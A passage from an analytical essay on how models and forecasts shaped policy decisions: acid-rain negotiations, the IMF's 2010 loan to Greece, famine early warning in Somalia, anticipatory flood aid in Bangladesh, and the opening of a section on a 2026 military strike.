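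The example also shows that B's delegates should check the cost of B's cuts and the share of its emissions that reaches the lake. The cheapest plan would move the cuts from B to A if that cost were above 2 a unit or that share were below 0.05. B would therefore gain by exaggerating its costs, so someone else needs to check the data a government supplies about itself.

### From the model to the Oslo protocol

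Governments supplied much of the data for RAINS. They reported their energy use and emissions, and national experts mapped the critical loads using common methods. A centre in the Netherlands combined these maps into one for Europe. The transfer figures came from a European monitoring programme, which compared its calculations with measurements from stations on the ground. Groups at Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute also built models, so negotiators could compare the results. This was a useful check on how each model searched for the cheapest plan, but a poorer one on the transfer figures and critical loads, because the models used largely the same data for these.

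Even the strictest available controls would not have brought deposition below the critical load everywhere in Europe. The negotiators therefore worked from a plan to close 60% of the gap between deposition in 1990 and the critical load. If the lake in the example can bear 30 units and receives 40, closing 60% of the gap means cutting deposition by 6 units. The choice of 60% was a political judgment about how much damage to accept and for how long. So was the decision to set the critical load for each square at a level that protected all but the most sensitive 5% of its ecosystems.

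In the protocol that they signed in Oslo in 1994, countries accepted very different cuts from their 1980 emissions.

| Country | By 2000 | By 2005 | By 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83% | 87% | |
| Sweden | 80% | | |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Poland | 37% | 47% | 66% |
| Spain | 35% | | |
| Portugal | 0% | 3% | |

These pledges followed the general pattern of the model's plan, with deep cuts where sulphur did a lot of damage and shallow ones at the edge of the continent. Politics changed the timetable, however, and Britain accepted roughly the cut in the 60% plan, but by 2010 instead of 2000.

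It is harder to say how much of this the model caused. Germany had begun fitting filters to its power stations in the 1980s, and the collapse of heavy industry after 1989 reduced emissions in eastern Europe without any treaty. Some governments probably pledged what they already expected to achieve. The clearest sign of the model's influence is that states replaced the equal percentage cuts of 1985 with unequal ones, which are much harder to defend at home without a calculation that other governments also accept.

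### A climate simulator for delegates

C-ROADS, a simulator that MIT and the non-profit group Climate Interactive helped develop, makes this kind of calculation much faster. A user enters the emissions that each country or group of countries promises, and within seconds the program shows the resulting global temperatures up to 2100. In an exercise called World Climate, participants play delegates who make pledges, see that the pledges are too weak, and negotiate again.

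In a 2018 study, Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants from eight countries before and after the exercise. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency about it and were more inclined to act. Because they experienced both the simulator and the role-play, the survey could not separate the effects of the two. It also measured knowledge and intentions, which are weak evidence of what real delegates would agree to. A delegate may understand that the pledges are too weak and still have instructions from her government to offer no more. To show that C-ROADS improves decisions, researchers would have to compare the agreements of similar groups who negotiated with and without it.

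### Opening the model to its users

A model that every party uses can also hide the assumptions they disagree on. Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, warns of a "false aura of objectivity" when technical experts from each side agree on a model and then hand the results to the politicians. The experts have their own interests, and the politicians tend either to accept the results at face value or to ignore them unless the results support a position already taken. The second habit resembles the selective adherence that experimenters looked for in Dutch civil servants.

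The usual reply is that the parties can inspect the model and change its inputs. MIT's seabed model allowed this from the start. A delegate who doubted its nickel price could enter another and see how the return changed. Samarasan also wants all parties to accept the use of a model, understand it at some level and feel that the process belongs to them, so he thinks negotiators should help build it. Since few diplomats can program, he suggests that they build a simple version together and use it to look for possible deals, which experts then test on the detailed model.

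This reply works best for disagreements about a number that is already in the model. It also assumes that each party has the staff to check the model. A large delegation can send economists to test 200 inputs, while a small island state may have one lawyer covering the whole conference, who has to trust someone else's check.

Changing the inputs does not help when the model leaves out what a party cares about. The seabed model of 1978 calculated cash flows, taxes and returns, so a delegate worried about life on the ocean floor could not use it to estimate the harm from mining, whatever nickel price they entered. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2025), makes a related criticism of the Authority's recent work on payments. It proposes allowing mining only if it brings humanity a net benefit after counting the loss of what the deep ocean provides. That would require a different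 model, and the states would first have to agree on how to value an ecosystem that scientists have barely explored.

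## The IMF's debt forecasts and the 2010 loan to Greece

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that can't borrow what they need elsewhere. It makes its own forecast of whether a government can carry its debt, whereas the countries negotiating over acid rain shared a model. The forecast limits how much the IMF may lend. In May 2010 its staff could not conclude that Greece met the debt requirement for a very large loan, so the IMF changed the rule and made the loan.

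The forecast, called a debt sustainability analysis, follows a government's debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year. Economists calculate it one year at a time:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + nominal growth) - primary surplus

The primary surplus is what the government collects minus what it spends on everything except interest, as a share of GDP. Suppose a country owes 130% of GDP, pays 5% interest and has a primary surplus of zero. If nominal GDP, which includes inflation, grows by 2%, the debt rises to 133.8% of GDP (130 × 1.05 / 1.02). If nominal GDP shrinks by 4%, the debt rises to 142.2% of GDP, although the government owes the same amount of money in both cases. To keep the debt at 130% of GDP, the government would need a primary surplus of 3.8% of GDP in the first case and 12.2%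 in the second.

Raising the surplus can slow growth, because higher taxes and lower spending leave people with less to spend. The fiscal multiplier measures this effect. With a multiplier of 0.5, spending cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce GDP by 0.5%. In the example, each point of lost growth adds about 1.3 points to the debt ratio. Ignoring lost tax revenue, those cuts would lower the ratio by about 0.35 points in the first year with a multiplier of 0.5, but raise it by 0.3 points with a multiplier of 1. Even in the second case, the cuts may lower the ratio later, because the government saves the money every year. But a forecaster who assumes too low a multiplier will expect the debt to peak too early and at too low a level.

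IMF staff run this calculation for the path they expect, called the baseline, and for stress tests with worse growth or higher interest rates. They then judge whether the debt is sustainable. By the IMF's current definition, debt is unsustainable when no politically and economically feasible policy offers a reasonable prospect of avoiding a restructuring, in which creditors accept less money or later payment. The equation cannot show what is politically feasible, so two economists who agree on every number can still disagree about whether the debt is sustainable.

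### The rule for very large loans

In 2010 a country could normally borrow up to 200% of its quota (its financial contribution to the IMF) in a year, and 600% in total. To lend more, the IMF had to find that the country needed an exceptional amount of foreign money, that its debt was sustainable "with high probability", that it had good prospects of borrowing from private lenders again, and that its reform programme was reasonably likely to succeed.

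The IMF had drawn up these conditions to protect itself from pressure to make large loans that were likely to fail. The debt condition worked like the triggers that release famine aid, except that it was meant to withhold money. According to the IMF's *Greece* (2013), an evaluation by its own staff, the loan to Greece was €30 billion, or 3,212% of the country's quota. No earlier IMF loan had been so large relative to quota. Euro area governments lent another €80 billion.

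### Two sentences in a staff report

A new Greek government announced in October 2009 that the year's budget deficit would be 12.5% of GDP instead of 4%. The final figure was 15.5%, and debt stood at 129% of GDP. By the time European governments invited the IMF to help in late March 2010, they had ruled out restructuring Greece's debt.

In 2016 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from the staff who design the loans, reported that senior officials had been almost evenly split among three views. Some thought Greece could manage without a restructuring. Others thought its debt could not be judged sustainable with high probability, and that a well-run restructuring was feasible. A third group shared the doubt about the debt but thought a restructuring was too risky, or impossible in the time available, because a large payment was due later in May 2010. The IMF's managing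 director accepted the Europeans' decision.

Staff could not say that Greece met the debt condition, so they proposed an exception for cases with a high risk of "international systemic spillovers", meaning that one country's crisis might spread widely. The IMF's lawyers advised that an exception for Greece alone would violate equal treatment, so the new rule applied to every member. The IMF later used it for Ireland and Portugal.

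The proposed exception appeared in two sentences of the staff report on the Greek loan. The IMF's executive board, which represents its member governments, had not been warned about it, and a note in April had given the preliminary view that Greece met all four conditions. Several directors noticed the sentences, but few understood what they meant until one director raised the matter at the meeting on 9 May. The board then approved the loan and the new rule together. Schadler (2016) points out in *Living with Rules* that the board had considered a similar exception when it first drew up the conditions, and had rejected it because it could favour larger members.

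The Independent Evaluation Office describes the change as a compromise that allowed officials who doubted that the debt was sustainable to support the loan without certifying something they did not believe. That was better in one respect than persuading them to write "high probability", because it left a record of their doubt. But the board hardly noticed that it was changing a rule, so it couldn't weigh the reasons for having it.

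### What the IMF forecast and what happened

| | IMF forecast, May 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in real GDP, 2009 to 2012 | -5.5% | -17% |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15% | 25% |
| Improvement in the primary balance, 2009 to 2011 | 7.7% of GDP | 8.1% of GDP |
| Debt in 2013, without a restructuring | about 155% of GDP | 170% of GDP (July 2011 forecast) |
| Borrowing from private lenders again | 2012 | did not happen; restructuring in March 2012 |

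Greece improved its budget by slightly more than planned, so a failure to cut the deficit does not explain why debt exceeded the forecast. However, the government made little progress on privatisation and other reforms that the IMF had expected to raise growth. If the economy is 17% smaller than in 2009 instead of 5.5% smaller, a debt-to-GDP ratio of 150% becomes about 171%, even if the government owes no more money.

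The staff's own stress tests had shown how fragile the plan was. In one, a combination of fairly mild shocks pushed debt above 220% of GDP by 2020, and it was still rising. In another, prices falling by 3% more than expected were enough to raise debt to 175% of GDP. This was a serious risk because Greece could not devalue its currency and needed lower wages and prices to compete abroad. Those cuts would also shrink nominal GDP, which would raise the ratio of debt to GDP.

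The staff had reported that the debt might not be sustainable, so leaders did not show automation bias in the usual sense of following a reassuring forecast and ignoring contrary evidence that the staff had missed. However, the IMF could not lend at all unless the baseline showed sustainable debt, and the baseline showed debt falling to 120% of GDP by 2020. With the growth and inflation that followed, and no restructuring, debt in 2020 would have been about 180% of GDP.

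### The argument over the multiplier

The 2010 forecast assumed a fiscal multiplier of 0.5, which staff later explained was the average they had used for advanced economies. Greece was a poor fit for that average. It traded relatively little with other countries, so its own firms would bear more of the lost spending, and it had no central bank of its own to cut interest rates and offset the loss. Later IMF programmes for Greece assumed a multiplier of about 1.

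The programme aimed to improve the primary balance by 10.3% of GDP between 2009 and 2011, after allowing for the recession, and the actual improvement was 12.7%. The planned improvement would reduce GDP by about 5% with a multiplier of 0.5, while the actual improvement would reduce it by nearly 13% with a multiplier of 1. The difference of 7.5 points is about two-thirds of the 11.5-point error in the GDP forecast, though this rough calculation leaves out the budget cuts of 2012. The rest of the error could reflect the stalled reforms, political turmoil and talk of Greece leaving the euro.

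Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, looked for the same mistake across advanced economies. Blanchard was then the IMF's chief economist. They compared each country's planned budget cuts with how far its growth fell short of the forecast. If forecasters had used the right multiplier, the two would be unrelated. If forecasters had assumed 0.5 and the true multiplier was 1, growth in a country that planned cuts worth 4% of GDP would fall short by two percentage points more than in a country that planned none. Blanchard and Leigh found that countries with larger planned cuts did grow less than expected, especially early in the crisis, and inferred that multipliers had been substantially higher than forecasters assumed. The relationship weakened in later years, perhaps because forecasters learned or because multipliers fell.

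The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that makes its own forecasts, disagreed. According to CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, the OECD suggested that the result depended on including Greece. A country with both very large cuts and a very large forecast error can tilt the fitted line for the whole sample. If the OECD is right, the study can't serve as independent evidence about Greece. Countries that planned the deepest cuts also tended to have the most frightened lenders and the weakest banks, so their growth might have disappointed even with smaller cuts.

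For Portugal, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance* cites a calculation that a multiplier of 0.8 would have removed about 40% of the error in GDP forecasts, and 1.1 would have removed all of the cumulative error. Economists chose those values after seeing the outcome, so the calculation shows that a higher multiplier could explain the error, but not that it did.

### Honest error or optimism under pressure

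A wrong multiplier may be an honest mistake, and the IMF was more pessimistic than the average private forecaster. It expected Greek GDP to fall by 4% in 2010 and 2.6% in 2011, while the private average was 3.6% and 1.6%. This is only weak evidence in the IMF's defence, because forecasters who use similar methods and data tend to make the same mistakes. The Independent Evaluation Office notes that in April 2010 two economists, Gros and Alcidi, thought a multiplier of 2.5 was possible and predicted a 15% drop in GDP. But among many forecasts, one will usually turn out close to the truth, so their success does not prove that the IMF should have known.

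The way the numbers fitted together is better evidence of pressure. Europe had fixed the size of the loans and ruled out a debt restructuring, and the baseline had to show sustainable debt, so staff could adjust only the budget cuts or the assumptions. Because the cuts were already enormous, the assumptions had to be favourable. The plan assumed that Greece would close only about three percentage points of a 20–30% competitiveness gap by 2013, which kept prices, and therefore nominal GDP, from falling much in the forecast. Yet it also assumed a quick recovery from 2012, without explaining where the growth would come from if Greek goods remained expensive.

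The later revisions are even harder to explain as honest error. A forecaster who has made a mistake should correct it as results come in, but the IMF largely kept its original growth projections until December 2011. In July 2011, when debt was far above the planned path and Greece had sold very little state property, the IMF raised its estimate of what those sales would earn from €12.5 billion to €50 billion. The Independent Evaluation Office calls this virtually an admission that the programme lacked money. The IMF substantially lowered its growth forecasts only after European governments agreed to a restructuring and easier loan terms, when it no longer needed the higher figures.

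The IMF's forecasts could be too optimistic without anyone ordering a false number. IMF staff toured London, Paris and Frankfurt in September 2010 to persuade investors that the programme would work. A former senior official told the Independent Evaluation Office that after selling the programme so hard, staff could not quickly change their message. It is unclear how common such optimism is. The Office describes it as a well-known feature of most IMF programmes, but a 2011 IMF review found no overall bias in the programmes' growth forecasts.

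Changing the lending rule was a failure separate from the IMF's forecasting errors. In May 2010, staff rightly doubted that Greece's debt was sustainable. The IMF changed the rule because of that doubt, before it could know how wrong its forecasts were. A more accurate multiplier would have made the debt look worse and increased the pressure for an exception, so a better forecast would not have solved this problem.

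### Buying time

The case for the loan is that a Greek default might have started a much larger crisis. The American bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed less than two years earlier, and European banks held large amounts of debt from Greece and other weak euro area countries. Greece would also have lost the financing for its deficit and had to balance its budget, excluding interest payments, almost at once. The loan gave Europe time to set up a €500 billion rescue fund for other countries. In its 2013 evaluation, the IMF called the programme a "holding operation" and agreed with the decision to lend, but acknowledged that an immediate restructuring would have been better for Greece.

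Greece bore much of the burden of this protection through a deeper recession. Taxpayers elsewhere also took on risk, because Greece used some of the official loans to repay private creditors in full, which left less private debt to restructure in 2012.

Whether the delay was worth it depends on how likely a wider crisis was and how much damage it would have done. The Independent Evaluation Office found no rigorous analysis of how not restructuring would affect investors in other countries. The exception therefore let the IMF set aside a debt test, for which it had at least a standard method, because of a danger it had not carefully measured. Under such deep uncertainty, leaders could still reasonably accept serious harm to avoid another Lehman. But this justifies a loan in May 2010 better than waiting almost two years to restructure. Two legal experts had estimated that a restructuring would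 take five to six months, and in February 2011 a group of European economists calculated that the effects on the rest of Europe would be manageable.

Outsiders know about these disagreements largely because the IMF evaluates its own decisions. Its rules require staff to review every exceptionally large loan within a year of the loan ending. Staff wrote the 2013 evaluation, and the department responsible for Europe was one of the two that cleared it for release. The Independent Evaluation Office was further removed from the decisions and interviewed people on several sides. The Peterson Institute (2016), an economics research group in Washington, judged the office's account of the restructuring decision balanced. But the office did not see all the papers written by the secret working groups that had considered the IMF's options, so it could not say whether the groups had discussed every alternative.

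### New rules and new tests

In January 2016, six months before the Office published its report, the IMF removed the exception. Its staff now argued that delaying action on debt might not prevent a crisis from spreading, because the delay did not address investors' main worry. The IMF can still make a very large loan when debt is sustainable but not with high probability. In that case, financing from other sources, including a restructuring, must make the debt more sustainable and give the IMF enough protection.

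The IMF also rebuilt the forecasts. In 2013 it introduced closer analysis for countries with high debt or large IMF loans. In 2021 it approved a new framework for countries that can borrow on financial markets. The 2021 framework separates the risk of debt stress, which a government might resolve by changing its policies, from the risk that the debt is unsustainable. It also shows a range of possible debt paths with their estimated probabilities, which fits a test of "high probability" better than a single baseline forecast does.

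The IMF and the World Bank run a separate framework for low-income countries. It compares measures such as debt payments with thresholds that depend on how much debt a country can carry. A country is at high risk if its baseline crosses a threshold more than once in ten years, and at moderate risk if only the stress tests do. According to Boston University, the results help determine which countries receive World Bank grants and how much debt relief a country needs in a restructuring.

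The IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) tests these ratings and finds that every country newly rated as in debt distress since 2018 had recently been rated at high risk. This is better than chance. If staff had picked a third of the countries at random, for example, they would have caught four out of four cases only about 1% of the time. But IMF and World Bank staff assign both ratings, so the test lacks a fully independent measure of distress.

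The ratings also produce many apparent false alarms. More than a third of the countries are at high risk in a typical year, but only about 5% of high-risk ratings have been followed by distress within two years. Some of the high-risk countries may have avoided distress by acting on the warning. Of 16 countries whose high-risk rating reflected problems expected within five years, 15 were carrying out reforms under an IMF programme. As with the minister's peacekeepers, nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. A false alarm may also do harm, because lenders who follow the ratings mechanically could refuse a country the money it needs.

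The forecasts behind the ratings seem fairly accurate over the short and medium term, although the pandemic makes this hard to judge. Over longer periods, staff have been too optimistic about exports and government revenue. If growth is one percentage point a year lower than forecast, the debt ratio is about 10% higher after ten years, before counting any surplus. Boston University makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the framework is biased against investment. Both criticisms could be right if staff overestimate a country's exports in general but underestimate how much a particular new road or power station would add to growth.

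In June 2026, IMF and World Bank staff proposed a model to estimate the probability that a low-income country's debt is unsustainable. They had previously relied on judgment alone to decide whether debt was sustainable. They wanted the model to give fewer false alarms than the stress ratings, because lenders might cut off a flagged country and so cause the crisis. They also proposed stronger checks for unrealistic forecasts and a label showing how far users can trust a country's debt data. The IMF's board reviewed a revised framework on 9 September and the World Bank approved it on 15 September. allAfrica (2026) reports that the two institutions expect to start using it in the second half of 2027. Under the June proposal, staff would still make the final judgment on sustainability, so they could overrule an unwelcome estimate, but the board could ask them why if it saw the model's result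 beside theirs.

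## Famine warnings and pre-agreed triggers for aid

The IMF set aside its debt test so it could lend. The usual failure with famine has been that analysts warn in time but governments withhold money until people are dying.

Aid agencies and governments describe hunger with a shared scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from phase 1 (little or none) to phase 5. An area is in famine, according to FEWS NET (2024), the Famine Early Warning Systems Network that the US government funds, when it meets three thresholds:

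- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people, the death threshold for famine is 20 deaths a day, or about 600 a month. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that households can be in phase 5 in an area that is not in famine, either because they make up less than 20% of all households there or because deaths have not reached the threshold. A minister who reads that a district is not in famine therefore can't conclude that nobody there is starving.

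Analysts from several organisations study the evidence together and have to agree on a conclusion. If they suspect famine, the Famine Review Committee, another group of experts on nutrition, health and food security, checks their work. The committee decides whether the findings are credible and whether the data justify the classification, according to UN News' *What is famine?*. When evidence on one of the thresholds is missing, the area may count as "famine likely". According to slides from the IPC, this is as severe as famine and differs only in how confident the analysts are. "Risk of famine" means that famine has a reasonable chance of happening, even if it is not the most likely outcome.

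The committee does turn findings down. In 2024 it reviewed a FEWS NET analysis of northern Gaza and did not find it plausible, because the evidence was uncertain and inconsistent. World Peace Foundation (2024) records that the committee said it could not determine whether the area had passed the famine thresholds, which is different from finding no famine.

These checks make a famine finding hard to dismiss but also a poor signal for when to send aid. One of the thresholds is a death rate, so by the time an area meets it, many people have already died.

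### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

In August 2010, FEWS NET forecast poor rains in the Horn of Africa because of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific Ocean. *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (Center for Global Development, 2011) quotes FEWS NET's warning that herding families in south and central Somalia were likely to become extremely short of food. The autumn rains failed. Third World Resurgence lists further alerts in November, February, March, May and June, and FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) notes that the March alert mentioned famine. The United Nations declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011. By then, FEWS NET and its partner in Somalia had produced 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings, by Bailey's count in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012).

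Donors had provided $309 million for the Somalia appeal by the day of the famine declaration. A month later the total was $625 million, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. The aid agencies had not asked for more because, according to *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013), they thought a larger appeal was politically unrealistic.

About 258,000 more people died in Somalia between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have died without the emergency, including 133,000 children under five. ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* gives a range of 244,000 to 273,000 for the total. Deaths peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011, according to LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years*, so the worst period began before the famine declaration that brought in funding.

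### Why donors waited

Bailey's report draws on interviews with 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and warning systems. Donor officials feared that if they paid for a crisis that never came, their superiors would call the money wasted. An aid worker told him, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." Officials who paid too late ran less risk, because many other donors had also paid late. Officials also had little to gain from paying early, since nobody can prove that a famine would otherwise have happened.

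Donors responded to estimates of deaths and malnutrition, but the early alerts were mostly about rain and food prices. One donor told Bailey that the warning in February 2011 was "not useful to unlock resources". Officials also found it hard to tell an exceptional warning from a routine one because Somalia was in crisis so often. Another interviewee described its map as "painted red every year".

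Politics probably mattered more. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the areas with the worst hunger, and under American law aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Funding for south and central Somalia halved between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support. The World Food Programme (WFP), the main UN agency for food aid, had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food, and al Shabaab then banned it from returning. The two studies that stress these causes share an author, so they are not independent, but the fall in funding and the legal penalties are matters of record.

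Donors relied on the warnings far less than their quality justified, which is the opposite of automation bias. This was not always because they distrusted the forecasts (algorithm aversion). A more accurate forecast would not have changed the decision of an official who believed it but feared for her job or cared more about weakening al Shabaab.

### The price of acting early

A donor can use the foreign minister's rule for peacekeepers and act when the chance of disaster exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it avoids. If early aid costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 40, the donor should act when the chance of disaster is above 25%. The loss avoided includes only the damage that early aid can prevent, so it may be 40 even for a drought that would do 100 of damage.

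The table shows what happens if she acts on 100 forecasts that all give the same chance of disaster and are accurate on average.

| Chance of disaster | Actions that prove unneeded | Total cost | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1,000 | 400 | -600 |
| 25% | 75 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 |
| 60% | 40 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 1,400 |

A donor who acts when the probability of famine is right at the threshold breaks even, with three in four of her actions proving unneeded. If she acts when the probability is 40%, she gains a great deal, although most of her actions still look like mistakes afterwards.

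Bailey estimates costs for two drought-prone areas. In Wajir, a district of Kenya, early action would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million. If early action made the emergency response unnecessary, donors should act when the chance of a crisis is above 33% in Wajir and 13% in southern Ethiopia. They would break even at about two unneeded actions for each crisis in Wajir and nearly seven in southern Ethiopia. Bailey's own figures, that donors could afford to be wrong three times in Wajir and eight times in Ethiopia, are slightly too high because they leave out the cost of acting early when the crisis does come.

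If early action saved only half the cost of an emergency response, both thresholds would double. But the estimates leave out the value of the lives saved, and including it would lower both thresholds.

A donor's official may use a very different threshold. Suppose an unneeded payment would harm her career by 10 and a late one by only 2, because other donors would share the blame. To protect herself, she should wait until the chance of disaster is above 83% (10 ÷ 12), even though 25% is the right threshold for the people she is supposed to help. Her employer could remove this conflict by judging her on whether she followed a sensible rule, and by judging the rule on its record over many forecasts. A 25% threshold allows for up to three unneeded payments in every four, so one unneeded payment is no evidence against the rule.

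### Deciding before the flood

A trigger puts this into practice if officials also agree in advance on a plan and a source of money. In 2020 the UN tried this approach along the Jamuna, a large river in Bangladesh that floods almost every summer.

The pilot had two thresholds. Agencies would get ready when a European flood model gave more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would stay above 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days. The river reaches that flow about once in five years. They would hand out aid when the Bangladeshi government's five-day forecast showed the water reaching 0.85 metres above the official danger level at the Bahadurabad gauge. Hassan (2021) explains in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* that people leave their homes when water covers the floor, at about one metre above the danger level. The forecast was typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so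 the planners set the threshold 15 centimetres lower.

Two senior UN officials approved the plan and the spending in late June, and the trigger came within days.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | The European forecast passes the first threshold |
| 11 July | The government forecast passes the second threshold |
| 14 July | The river passes the second threshold, a day earlier than forecast; more than half of the households that will receive cash get it |
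| 16 July | The river peaks at the gauge |
| 30 July | The last households receive cash |

On 4 July, a Saturday and a holiday, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) released $5.2 million to three agencies, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. Within four hours, the agencies had authority to spend the money, which CERF reported was its fastest allocation ever. The previous year, CERF cash had reached people 100 days after the flood peaked.

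### What the cash did

WFP sent 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Importance of Being Early?* by comparing these households with others on the same lists that got nothing.

The researchers could not assign the cash at random in an emergency, but WFP's payment method gave them a comparison group. To save time, WFP had hired only one mobile-payment company, bKash, and excluded households without a working bKash account. Ten to 12 weeks later, the researchers telephoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for the cash and 2,235 that it had excluded. They compared households within the same village or group of villages, so that both groups had faced similar flooding.

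| Outcome | Households without the cash | Difference with the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action before the flood | 53% | +5.7 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +3.9 points |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | -18 points |

The last result is the most striking and the least certain. The researchers asked about it only in a second survey of 1,441 households, five months after the flood, which relied on people's memories. Their earlier working paper, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), put the reduction at 36%, compared with 62% in the published article. Both versions suggest that the cash prevented hunger, but the size of the effect is unclear.

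Excluded households had slightly less schooling, but this is unlikely to explain the effects on welfare, which were similar when the researchers looked only at people with no schooling. The households may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, and the researchers had no data on their income or wealth from before the flood.

A more basic limit is that the study compared early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that cash before a flood does more good than the same amount a week after it. Some households received cash a few days earlier than others relative to the local flood peak, but the benefit of an extra day was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The main evidence for speed is that households without cash took fewer precautions, lost more livestock and fed their children less during the three months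 when they would normally have been waiting for aid. By five months, their children were eating about as well as children in households that received it.

The researchers also could not tell whether the money itself helped or the warning it implied. Only 60% of the households that received no cash said they had received any warning, and people may have taken an unexpected payment as a sign that a flood was coming. If so, a text message would provide part of the benefit at almost no cost.

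The pilot also left the problem of blame largely untested, because the flood came. When the planners applied their thresholds to the years since 1987, they found five in which the agencies would have got ready, but the river went on to pass the second threshold in only two of them. Donors have yet to show how they would react to a run of years like the other three. Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent before a flood that never comes still reaches poor people who need food, so its real cost is lower than the sum spent. This is less true of money spent on moving animals or delivering storage drums.

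### When the river changes

A trigger keeps nervous officials from overriding a decision, but it also prevents them from using what they learn later. The planners meant the second threshold to mark a flood that comes about once in ten years, but Hassan found that the river had passed it in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. The ten-year flood level estimated from records since 1991 was 20 centimetres higher than the level estimated from the full record. He thought silt in the channel or climate change might be responsible.

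If nobody had checked, the fund could have followed its rule and paid out for ordinary floods until it had nothing left for a severe one. Officials make a commission error when they release money because a threshold has been passed, despite good evidence that the threshold is wrong, and a signed plan makes the error easier to defend.

A trigger can also fail by not activating when a disaster occurs. Anticipation Hub's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability* reports that the pilot's thresholds were not met in 2021 or 2022, and the fund released nothing. In June 2022, flash floods hit another part of Bangladesh. Forecasters had predicted the rain three days ahead, but aid agencies took no action before the floods, according to PreventionWeb. A gauge on the Jamuna could not have detected these floods. Officials make an omission error if they treat an unmet threshold as a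 sign that the whole country is safe.

Letting officials override the trigger would help with both problems but would bring back the delays and politics that the trigger was meant to avoid. It is better to correct a threshold between flood seasons, when no payment depends on the change. In 2010, by contrast, the IMF rewrote its debt rule in the same meeting that approved the Greek loan. In Bangladesh, planners refined the scheme after it paid out again in July 2024, according to ReliefWeb.

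### Triggers in a war

Seal and Bailey suggest that pre-agreed triggers could free famine relief from political decisions. In Somalia, a trigger based on failed rains could have released money in early 2011, months before the famine declaration. But they also list five things agencies need to respond: staff on the ground, access to the people in need, money, the capacity to deliver aid, and protection from prosecution. A trigger provides only the money. WFP would still have been absent, and anyone who delivered food would still have risked prosecution under American law. Some groups, including the Red Cross and Islamic charities, did have access, so funding them early could have saved lives, though nobody can say how many.

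War is also much harder to forecast than a river. ViEWS, a system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Wars tend to continue from one month to the next, so a forecast that repeats recent deaths will look accurate, and ViEWS is useful only if it beats that baseline. In a competition it organised for October 2020 to March 2021, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths in Africa. It was hard to beat a forecast of no change by much, although combining the teams' models gave better results than the average single model. Such forecasts can help donors rank countries by danger, but they are weakest on sudden outbreaks in peaceful places, where a trigger would be most valuable.

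### Disputed findings and missing data

A government at war may have reasons to contest a famine finding. In August 2025 the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and Israel rejected the finding. Israeli officials objected that the analysts had halved the malnutrition threshold to 15%, and that recorded deaths from hunger were far below the threshold of two per 10,000 people a day. The IPC replied that 15% was its established threshold for measurements of children's upper arms, while 30% applied to measurements of weight and height. That answers the malnutrition objection well, but the objection about deaths is stronger, because the IPC's committee had no full count and inferred from other evidence that deaths had passed the threshold. However, if the IPC always required a full count, anyone who controlled access to a war zone could prevent a famine finding by keeping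 researchers out.

In December 2024, Sudan's government went further and suspended its cooperation with the IPC just before a report that found famine in five areas of the country. If a donor's trigger required the affected government to endorse the finding, that government could block the aid.

Data can also disappear because of decisions made far from the famine. FEWS NET stopped publishing in late January 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid, and resumed later that year. During the gap, a trigger tied to its forecasts would have released nothing, however bad the harvest. An official who saw no alert might also have assumed there was no danger. NORAD's computers sent messages constantly, even when they had no attack to report, so that other command posts would notice if the line failed. An aid fund could similarly treat a missing forecast as a reason to look for other evidence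 within a set number of days.

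## The Minab school strike and other failures of military decision aids

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Some of the staff who prepared the targets had reportedly expected a computer system to flag outdated intelligence, but they got no such warning about the school. An aid official would make the same kind of mistake by assuming that nobody is starving because there has been no famine alert.

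### The evidence about the strike

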